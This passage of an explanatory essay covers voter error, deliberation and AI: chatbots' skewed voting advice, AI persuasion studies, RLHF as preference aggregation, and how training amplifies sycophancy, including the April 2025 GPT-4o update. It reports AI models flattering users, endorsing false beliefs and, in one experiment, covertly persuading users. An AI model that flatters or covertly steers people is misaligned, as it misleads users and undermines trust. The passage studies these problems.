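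Other critics doubted that the gap between economists and the public was as large as Caplan claimed. The political scientist Roderick Kiewiet and the economist Andrea Mattozzi argued that Americans were friendlier to free trade than he had said, and the economist Donald Wittman thought he had exaggerated the disagreement overall. Caplan replied that Kiewiet and Mattozzi relied too much on one survey question, and that economists and the public disagreed more than the American far left and far right did.

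On the immigration question in particular, someone who dislikes immigration for cultural reasons may call it a major economic problem just to register a complaint, so the 47% may include people who hold no firm belief about its economic effects. The survey is good evidence that the public tends to err in one direction on some economic questions, but poor evidence of how large those errors are.

### How informed voters would choose

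Political scientists have also compared voters with better-informed but otherwise similar people, which avoids treating economists as the standard. In 1996, Larry Bartels used surveys from six US presidential elections to estimate how knowledge affected the votes of people with similar social backgrounds. He then calculated how the whole electorate would have voted if everyone had been fully informed.

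On average, a voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. Much of this error cancelled out when the votes were added up, but enough remained to decide a close election. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

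Scott Althaus used a similar method for opinions on policy. Caplan notes that Althaus found knowledge generally moved different social groups in the same direction, and that better-informed people in every income bracket were more favourable to free markets. The political scientist Robert Erikson, quoted in Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, objected that Althaus's informed electorate would be less keen on government services but more supportive of taxation, which is hard to describe as a simple move to the right.

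These studies assume, without informing anyone to test it, that uninformed people who learned more would come to think like the informed people they otherwise resemble. But people who follow politics closely may differ from otherwise similar people in temperament or values that the surveys didn't measure. They may also have learned their opinions and their facts from the same sources. The method can show that ignorance is unlikely to be harmless, but its estimate of what informed voters would want is less reliable.

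### Beliefs about housing

Beliefs about housing offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare them with what happens to rents. Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija asked residents of American cities and suburbs what would happen if their region's housing stock suddenly grew by an extra 10%. Only about 30–40% expected prices and rents to fall, although most studies of real housing markets find that new building lowers them.

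Respondents mostly answered correctly when asked about the supply of other goods, so they weren't simply confused by supply and demand. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern well either. Nearly all the renters, and even a majority of the homeowners, said they wanted cheaper housing in their city. Such voters could repeatedly reject new flats even though they want the lower rents the flats would bring.

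### Voting for people and punishing them

In another reply to Caplan, the philosopher Loren Lomasky pointed out that even if American voters are wrong about policy, they seldom decide it directly. In federal elections, they choose members of Congress, who have professional advice. Many voters cannot name their own representative, so they can hardly control how that person votes on immigration.

Caplan answered that a politician can gain from taking the popular side even if few voters notice, because those who do may change their votes. He also challenged critics to name existing policies that most people oppose, since surveys usually find the typical respondent content with the status quo. This only partly supports his view, because people may come to accept a policy after living with it for years.

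Lomasky thought elections were still useful because voters can remove bad officials. This works only if voters punish officials for things the officials can control. In July 1916, sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast. Bartels and Christopher Achen later estimated that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November, although he had no control over them. They also argued that voters punish presidents for droughts and floods.

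Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall checked the shark result against every fatal shark attack in US history and presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey estimate shrank when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis. When they applied the original method to states and years without shark attacks, it often produced equally large "effects".

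A similar dispute concerns college football. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo found in 2010 that when the local team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent party gained 1.6 percentage points of the vote. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes concluded in 2015 that this was probably a coincidence. The apparent effect was stronger where people cared less about college football, and professional football, which is more popular, had no such effect.

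Some later evidence did support an effect on opinion. Ethan Busby, James Druckman and Alexandria Fredendall surveyed students at the two universities that played for the 2015 national championship, and found that the result affected their approval of President Obama. But a change in approval after a game doesn't show that votes would change too.

Voters can more reasonably judge officials on how they handle bad weather. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that American voters did punish presidents and governors for storm damage, but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained votes. Together, these studies give little reason to think that irrelevant events often swing elections, but there is considerably better evidence that voters share errors about policy.

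### Extra votes and expert vetoes

Caplan's preferred remedy is to leave more decisions to markets. He also suggests giving university graduates an extra vote, as Britain did until 1949 by letting them vote in university constituencies as well as where they lived. Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* had already proposed extra votes for educated people.

Giving graduates extra votes would give up equal voting for a small correction to voters' shared mistakes. By Caplan's estimate, 26% of the most educated Americans saw excessive immigration as a major economic problem. Suppose a quarter of voters are graduates, and 26% of them hold this view, compared with 54% of everyone else. The view would then have 47% of the vote. It would have about 43% if graduates got two votes each, and about 37% if they got five.

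Estlund objected that educated voters differ from other people in more than knowledge. Before 1949, graduates were whiter, richer and more often male than the general population. Many political questions, such as when to risk soldiers' lives abroad, are partly moral. Estlund saw no reason to assume that these graduates would have answered such questions better, and gave racial justice as an example.

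Caplan replied that educated people tend to be more tolerant, which has some force. He also replied that his results held after he adjusted for race, sex and income. That adjustment can show what economists would believe if they resembled the public, but it misses the objection because it doesn't change who would hold the extra votes.

Estlund's deeper objection is that knowing what is best doesn't entitle anyone to rule others. A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent. Caplan answers that a bad vote, unlike a bad choice about one's own health, harms everyone else. That harm is a reason to limit what any voter, educated or not, can impose on others.

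Caplan's other proposal is to let a panel of economists strike down laws as "uneconomical", much as a court strikes down unconstitutional ones. Specialists at central banks already set interest rates. But a veto can only block changes, so the panel could stop a new limit on immigration but not remove an old one. Its members would also share their profession's blind spots, so even a unanimous panel might be wrong.

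Lomasky added that early twentieth-century American reformers had already handed many decisions to expert commissions, and the results did not impress him. Another obstacle, which Caplan acknowledges, is that a majority is unlikely to vote to reduce its own power. As a fallback, he suggests that officials use whatever freedom they have to ignore mistaken voters, but this depends on the voters not minding much.

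### Deliberation among random samples

Another approach keeps votes equal but gives a few people time to learn. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

Opinions can change a great deal. In eight of these polls, which Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing national policy. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending, so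 the news of those weeks is unlikely to have caused the change.

Participants may change their opinions without correcting a mistake. They might follow the most confident speaker or absorb a slant in the briefing papers, and then they would all share a new error. The Texas result partly reflects values, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. A stricter test would ask questions with known answers, such as how new building affects rents, and check whether participants moved towards the correct answers.

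What the sample has learned is also hard to pass on. In 2004, 160 randomly chosen citizens of British Columbia studied voting systems for most of a year and recommended a new one by 146 to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters approved it, short of the 60% the government required. Most of those voters had not taken part in the discussions. If the sample only advises, the decision returns to people who still have their original evidence, but if it decides by itself, everyone else loses their vote on the question.

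### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voters used to take advice from many different people, but AI chatbots can give millions of them advice from the same few systems. In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. *AP warns* (2025) reported that chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

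The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each of the 15 parties in the Dutch parliament and asked which party each voter should support (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien 2025, *Fact check*). If every party had come first for its own typical voters, each would have come first in about 7% of cases. Instead, the far-right PVV came first in about 30% and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA in about 25%.

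An official at the authority said that one party in each half of the political spectrum had in effect absorbed the others. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. One of these was DENK, which draws much of its support from people with a migrant background. A chatbot would probably have advised a DENK voter to vote for another party.

Although the four chatbots came from different companies, a voter who checked one against another would often have seen a wrong answer confirmed. Kohli's panel of AI judges had the same weakness.

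How much this matters depends on how many people follow the advice. In the opinion-leader model described earlier, voters with a competence of 0.6 can overrule a leader's mistakes unless they follow the leader more than one time in six. If their competence is only 0.52, that limit drops to one time in 26. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. The Dutch election result shows no obvious sign of the bias, since the centrist party D66 won the most votes although chatbots had seldom put it first.

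Better-designed tools might reduce voters' errors without telling anyone how to vote. The established Dutch voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, compare a voter's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' published positions, using a method that anyone can inspect, but people guess when they don't understand a question. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe a Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms using answers written by researchers, and a German one, Wahl.Chat, that draws on party manifestos and indicates when a manifesto has no answer.

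### Persuasion by AI

Chatbots can also be used to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy statement, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Talking with ordinary members of the public changed participants' agreement by 4.7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a chat about something non-political. The change was 6.9 points for professional canvassers, 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, and about 13 for the AI models.

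The AI model's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. If many voters hear the same false claim from a model, they could therefore all come to believe it and feel better informed. But the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later.

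Those participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most chatbot users rarely have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For the first four weeks, it did not try to persuade anyone. For the next eight, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

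| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion. But the rarity of these mentions only partly explains their weak effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a long argument.

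The covert chatbot's one-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The experiment also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so it was not designed to shift the group as a whole. A company that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way, creating a systematic error. A real one-point shift would then be enough to turn 49.5% of the vote into 50.5%. But the company would risk discovery. Users of the covert chatbot were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

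Voters may also start the conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues report that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If the typical user had ten conversations that week, roughly one in a thousand users asked whom or what to vote for. The midterm elections were more than a month away, so more people may ask as voting day approaches.

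## How AI training aggregates people's preferences

The chatbots that advise voters have learned from people's choices. Developers ask people to pick the better of two answers, combine the choices into one score, and train the model to raise that score. The engineers who developed this method mostly saw it as a way to measure a judgement that people share. When people disagree, it is also a rule for aggregating their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that studies it as an aggregation rule.

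### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. It has three steps:

1. Annotators, who are usually paid workers, read a question and two answers and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score.
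3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer y has score r(y) and answer z has score r(z), the chance that an annotator prefers y is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1.1 points wins 75% of the time. The formula gives every annotator the same chance of choosing a given answer. If 75 out of 100 annotators choose y over z, it treats the other 25 choices much like accidental errors, even if those annotators have good reasons to prefer z.

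The annotators also differ from an ordinary electorate. Companies choose them, often through contractors, and most of the people who will use the model have no vote. Annotators who compare more answers have more influence.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer in the set. Ranking answers by this score gives the same order as the points system described earlier. The Bradley–Terry model also produces this order, and the key equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. The proof assumes that developers know exactly what share of annotators prefers each answer to each of the others, compare every pair equally often, and can freely set the model's score for each answer.

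1. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely, so each pair adds p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)) to the total that it maximises.
2. As r(y) rises, this amount changes at the rate p(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)), which is the actual share minus the predicted share.
3. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the total, so these differences add up to zero across all of y's opponents. The average predicted chance that y wins therefore equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda score.
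4. Now let each answer also face itself, with a half chance of winning. This doesn't affect the order of the Borda scores. The predicted average for y is now the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over every answer z in the set, including y. This is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it rises as r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

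Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot how to get to a museum. It can suggest a short route with steps, a slightly longer route with a ramp, or a taxi. Of 100 annotators, 90 walk easily and rank the answers steps, ramp, taxi. The other ten use wheelchairs and rank them ramp, taxi, steps. The best-fitting scores are about 3.9 for the steps, 2.4 for the ramp and 0 for the taxi.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
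|---|---|---|
| Steps or ramp | 90% | 82% |
| Steps or taxi | 90% | 98% |
| Ramp or taxi | 100% | 92% |

Every prediction is wrong by about eight percentage points, but the average prediction for each option matches its Borda score. The two predictions for the steps, 82% and 98%, average 90%, and the steps have a Borda score of 0.90. The ramp has a score of 0.55 and the taxi 0.05.

### When a minority's needs disappear

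Majority rule would also choose the steps here, but the two methods can disagree. If 40 of the 100 annotators used wheelchairs, the steps would still beat each alternative by 60 to 40. The steps would have a Borda score of 0.60, but the ramp would score 0.70 because it would beat the steps 40% of the time and the taxi every time. In this example, wheelchair users get the ramp under the Borda method if they make up more than a third of the annotators, whereas majority rule would require more than half.

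Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger backing. This can help a fairly large minority that strongly dislikes the majority's favourite. Critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

A minority of ten gets no such help, and the third step of training makes matters worse. In theory, the trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model suggested the steps 50% of the time, the ramp 40% and the taxi 10%. The trained model would suggest the ramp 15% of the time with β = 1, and less than 1% of the time with β = 3. It would then almost never suggest the only route that wheelchair users can manage, even though the walkers barely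 mind which route they take.

A good reward model will score the ramp higher when a visitor mentions using a wheelchair. The danger is greater when people don't know they need to mention something, or when they disagree about values and no extra detail would settle the matter.

### Duplicates, majority labels and unanimous choices

The wheelchair users' result also depends on which other answers the annotators see, even when nobody's preferences change. In the case with ten wheelchair users, if the set contains nine differently worded versions of the taxi answer, the ramp beats all nine every time. This raises its Borda score to 0.91, just above the 0.90 for the steps. With 40 wheelchair users, adding three versions of the ramp answer has the opposite effect. If annotators split evenly between the versions, each scores 0.58, and the steps win with 0.60.

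Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. They prove that adding a near-copy then changes the scores only slightly. Someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

Developers sometimes collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Training then ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. The steps would still win with 40 or even 49 wheelchair users, because a 51–49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have used majority labels, treating the rest of the information as noise.

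Real reward models can't set each score freely, because they calculate all their scores from shared parameters so that they can judge answers no annotator has seen. Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Standard voting rules don't make this mistake. The proof doesn't show how often reward models make it.

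### The Moral Machine

Another approach is to estimate each person's values separately and then average them. Its best-known test used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill if it had to kill one. Each session presented 13 dilemmas that differed in features such as the victims' age and sex and whether they were crossing legally.

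Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these choices from 1.3 million people. They represented each person's values as a list of 23 weights showing how much each feature mattered to that person. They averaged these lists into one set of weights, which a car could use to score its options in a fraction of a second. They meant this as a last resort for cases that engineering and the law had left open.

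To test the average, they compared its choices with the result of a Borda count among simulated voters drawn from the 1.3 million. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the test shows that the average imitates the majority well, but not that it treats minorities well.

Noothigattu and colleagues admitted that visitors might be badly informed or answer carelessly, but believed that "much of this noise cancels out". That is reasonable for careless clicks, but combining their answers wouldn't remove a prejudice that most visitors shared.

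### Averaging the values of two groups

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority would fare under this kind of averaging. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same value vector. All vectors have length 1, so they differ only in direction, and the angle between two vectors measures disagreement. If the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart reach opposite verdicts in a fraction θ/180 of cases.

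Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the population and the vectors are at 90 degrees, so the groups disagree on half of all cases.

1. Let the majority's vector be (1, 0) and the minority's (0, 1). The weighted average is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4).
2. The angle between this average and the majority's vector has a tangent of 0.4/0.6, so it is 33.7 degrees.
3. The minority wins a dispute when the average gives a different verdict from the majority's vector. This happens in 33.7/90 of disputes, or about 37%.

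At 150 degrees, the minority's vector is (−0.87, 0.5). The average is (0.25, 0.2), which is 38.3 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 38.3/150 of disputes, or about 26%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 17% | 40% | 20% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150 degrees | 83% | 26% | 6% |

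A minority that nearly agrees with the majority wins almost its proportional share of their disputes. As the disagreement grows, the two groups' vectors increasingly cancel out, and most of what remains points in the majority's direction, so the minority wins a smaller share. It still does better than it would if the groups voted on each case, because it would then lose every dispute.

The groups can also misreport their values. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true values, whatever the minority reports. In the 90-degree example, the majority turns its report about 42 degrees away from the minority, to (0.75, −0.67). The weighted average is then 0.6 × (0.75, −0.67) + 0.4 × (0, 1), or about (0.45, 0), which points in the direction of the majority's true values. The minority can't do better by changing its own report, so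 this is a pure equilibrium, a pair of fixed reports where neither group gains by changing only its own. In any pure equilibrium of this model, the majority wins every dispute.

There isn't always a pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed reports where neither group can gain by changing its own. With a 40% minority, one exists only if the angle is less than about 138 degrees, so there is none at 150 degrees.

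These results depend on the groups knowing each other's size and reports. Casual visitors to a website have little reason to work out such a strategy, but a political party or industry lobby might if the average were going to govern real cars. The results also assume that everyone in a group agrees, which is extreme, but Feffer and colleagues use this assumption only to make the effect easy to see.

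They consider two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the values of one randomly chosen person gives a 40% minority its way 40% of the time, and nobody gains by lying. But a single random draw then decides even life-and-death rules, and everyone else's values are ignored.

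### Proportional rules on the same survey

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) tried to give minorities a fairer share of the Moral Machine's decisions. They trained a separate model on the answers from each of 197 countries. In each of 100 rounds, every model voted for the option it scored highest out of 100. Since the countries agreed about most randomly chosen dilemmas, the researchers selected options that would divide them.

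One study compared several perpetual voting rules, which share out a series of decisions among voters, with a plain vote in each round. One of these rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter the same voting budget and deducts each decision from its supporters' budgets. With 197 countries voting on 100 decisions, each decision uses up the budgets of 1.97 voters, so 20 countries that always agree have enough for ten decisions.

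They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. It mostly matched the plain vote rather than blending the countries' views, making the same choice in 84% of rounds. All five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally among countries, and the country at the 25th percentile of satisfaction did better under them.

This is useful evidence that training one model on balanced data doesn't produce balanced decisions, but weaker evidence that proportional rules would be fair in practice. The voters were countries, so Malta counted as much as India, and averaging within each country had already hidden the views of any minority there. Sharing out decisions among groups is also a strange way to settle who dies in an accident, because a victim gains nothing if another group's values decide the next crash. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small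 and say it doesn't justify using such models in real applications.

### What single comparisons can't reveal

A comparison, like an ordinary ballot, doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one option. If annotators sometimes choose at random, their choices give some evidence of this, because people who care more choose more consistently. But that evidence is lost when each person makes only one comparison and developers pool the results.

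Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores now standing for what each answer is worth to that person. In one population, 90 people slightly prefer answer A and choose it 60% of the time, while ten strongly prefer B and choose A only 1% of the time. Overall, A wins 54.1% of comparisons. But B is better overall, because A is worth about 36 units more than B to the 90 people combined, while B is worth about 46 units more than A to the ten combined. In another population, everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 54.1% of the time, so A is better even though the pooled data are the same.

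Asking each person for a second comparison can help tell the two populations apart. If each person judged two similar pairs, their two choices would match about 57% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify a population's mix of preferences. How long people take to decide may also show how strongly they feel.

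Gölz and colleagues, whose results appear in the same survey, calculated how much welfare relying on single comparisons can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the largest possible ratio of the best option's welfare to the chosen option's welfare. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a higher η means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. With η = 5, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the one worth 1 99.3% of the time.

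| Method | Worst-case distortion when η is large |
|---|---|
| Standard training, without the penalty for drifting | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| Best possible method using one comparison per person | About η/2 |

If η were 20, the best possible guarantee would be a ratio of roughly 10, while standard training could guarantee no better than about 20. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable because, when η is large, people choose consistently even if they hardly care, so it is hard to tell from their choices how strong their preferences are. These ratios describe worst cases, and the loss on ordinary questions may be far smaller.

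### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery achieves the η/2 guarantee. It assigns each answer a probability instead of picking one answer. The probabilities ensure that when a random annotator compares an answer drawn from the lottery with any alternative, the drawn answer is at least as likely to win as to lose.

A maximal lottery is most useful when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Suppose A beats B by 55% to 45%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 65% to 35%. The maximal lottery picks A with probability one third, B with one half and C with one sixth. Against A, for example, it breaks even, because B loses by 10 points half the time and C wins by 30 points a sixth of the time. Giving each answer a single score can't represent the cycle, because it would place one of the three on top.

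Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by training a model to produce answers that people prefer to those from other versions of the model, a method known as Nash learning from human feedback. A user may then get different answers to the same question on different days. Adding a near-copy of an answer can change the other answers' chances of being chosen, although adding an exact copy doesn't.

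A maximal lottery's biggest disadvantage for minorities is that it puts all its probability on any answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the museum example with 40 wheelchair users, it would always select the steps, while the Borda count would select the ramp. The lottery has the better worst-case guarantee for total welfare, but this doesn't make it better for a particular minority.

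### Training for the worst-off group

Developers could instead divide annotators into groups, train a reward model for each, and choose the answers that give the worst-off group the highest score. Suppose walkers score the steps 1 and the ramp 0.9, while wheelchair users score the steps 0 and the ramp 1. The worst-off group's score is 0 for the steps and 0.9 for the ramp, so developers would choose the ramp, even if only one annotator in a thousand used a wheelchair.

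The rule can leave everyone else much worse off. It prefers an answer worth 0.5 to everyone over one worth 1 to 99 groups and 0.49 to the hundredth. Applying it also requires knowing which group is worst off, which comparisons alone can't show. Adding five points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. But it could change which group appears to be worst off. Small groups supply little data, and someone has to decide which groups count. If a group enjoys insults aimed at others, its low scores for answers without them could also make the rule rank those answers low.

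Some of these conflicts go away if different users can get different answers. Developers can train several reward models, show users a range of answers, or adapt the model to each person. This works well for directions to a museum, but it can't settle how a car should treat pedestrians who never chose its settings. A chatbot that adapts to each user's opinions may also reinforce their mistakes.

### How a liking for agreement becomes sycophancy

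All these methods assume that people's choices are worth following, but annotators can share errors as well as preferences. One likely error is preferring answers that agree with the user. A model trained on such choices may become sycophantic, endorsing the user's beliefs even when they are false.

Researchers had often observed that models became more sycophantic after training on human feedback, but they couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the annotators' choices, the training method or the combination of the two. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace mathematically how the annotators' choices affect the model through training.

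Suppose users often say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the original model agrees with them 20% of the time. Annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer therefore scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the correction. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β).

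| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If annotators had preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with β = 10 would have reduced agreement to about 3%. Training amplifies a slight preference among annotators, much as a large electorate amplifies a slight lean among voters under Condorcet's jury theorem. However, training can only change how often the model gives answers it already gives. If the original model never agreed that Sydney was the capital, training could not make it agree.

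When answers differ more, a simple majority of comparisons doesn't determine the direction of training. Shapira and colleagues show that the average log-odds matter if the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in three-quarters of the pairings, but only 5% of the time in the remaining quarter, where the agreeing answers are absurd. The average then favours correction, and light training reduces sycophancy. Very strong training could still increase it if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores.

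They also tested several publicly available reward models on factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

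The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the answers in the first test came from models told to agree or to correct, and companies' private reward models may behave differently. The reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so annotators' preference for agreement is far from overwhelming.

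Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. Developers would also need to reliably detect agreement and know which beliefs are false, and judging falsehood is much harder for political claims than for capitals.

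### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and trial users seemed to like it.

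Users' approval therefore counted in favour of the update twice, in training and in the decision to release it. Many people liked being agreed with, and each rating looked harmless by itself. No minority was overriding others or being overridden. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

It does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the questions also judge the answers. An independent annotator may not share the misconceptions of the user who wrote the question. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

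### Errors that annotators might share at work

Annotators' working conditions could also bias many of them in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who read distressing material all day may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose one choice in five comes from someone in this state, and being in it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. If opinion would otherwise be evenly split, that answer wins 53% of comparisons, however many annotators there are. Its score rises by about 0.12 points, and training with β = 10 would more than triple its odds.

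Annotators who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated errors. If 1,000 of them work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 48 independent people by Kish's formula. This correlation wouldn't change the size of the lean, but would make it harder to measure precisely.

This is a hypothesis with made-up numbers. Researchers have documented psychological strain among content moderators, who do similar work, but have little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether annotators' choices drift over a shift or after they see many disturbing prompts. AI companies hold most of the records needed for this check.

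### Replacing the annotators

The 2026 results make it less plausible that collecting more comparisons of the same kind will solve either problem. The proof about Borda scores and the main analysis of sycophancy both assume unlimited data. More annotators would make the scores more precise, but the ten wheelchair users would still lose, and annotators would still share a liking for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues think their findings support relying less on human ratings. For some tasks, developers can reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a test of computer code or a proof checker. A sound check does not reward agreement. Developers can also write down principles and have an AI model judge answers by them, a method called constitutional AI. This may avoid some human biases, but the judging models can share errors of their own, as the nine in Kohli's panel did.

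Written principles don't remove the need for aggregation either. Halpern and colleagues point out that people with different values still have to agree on the principles, and that someone has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. A rule that directions must be accessible to everyone would put the ramp first no matter how few annotators used wheelchairs, much as a constitutional right protects a chapel from a vote. But wheelchair users would first have to persuade whoever writes the rules to include it.

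## What changes when a machine carries out the majority's wishes exactly

A majority relies on people to carry out its decisions. If the hill's residents vote to expel a religious group from the valley, someone has to list the members, knock on their doors and move them out. Anyone involved can delay, make exceptions or refuse. A machine that followed the same instructions exactly would remove these chances to soften or block an order, whether the order was to harm a minority or to protect one.

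### Officials who drag their feet

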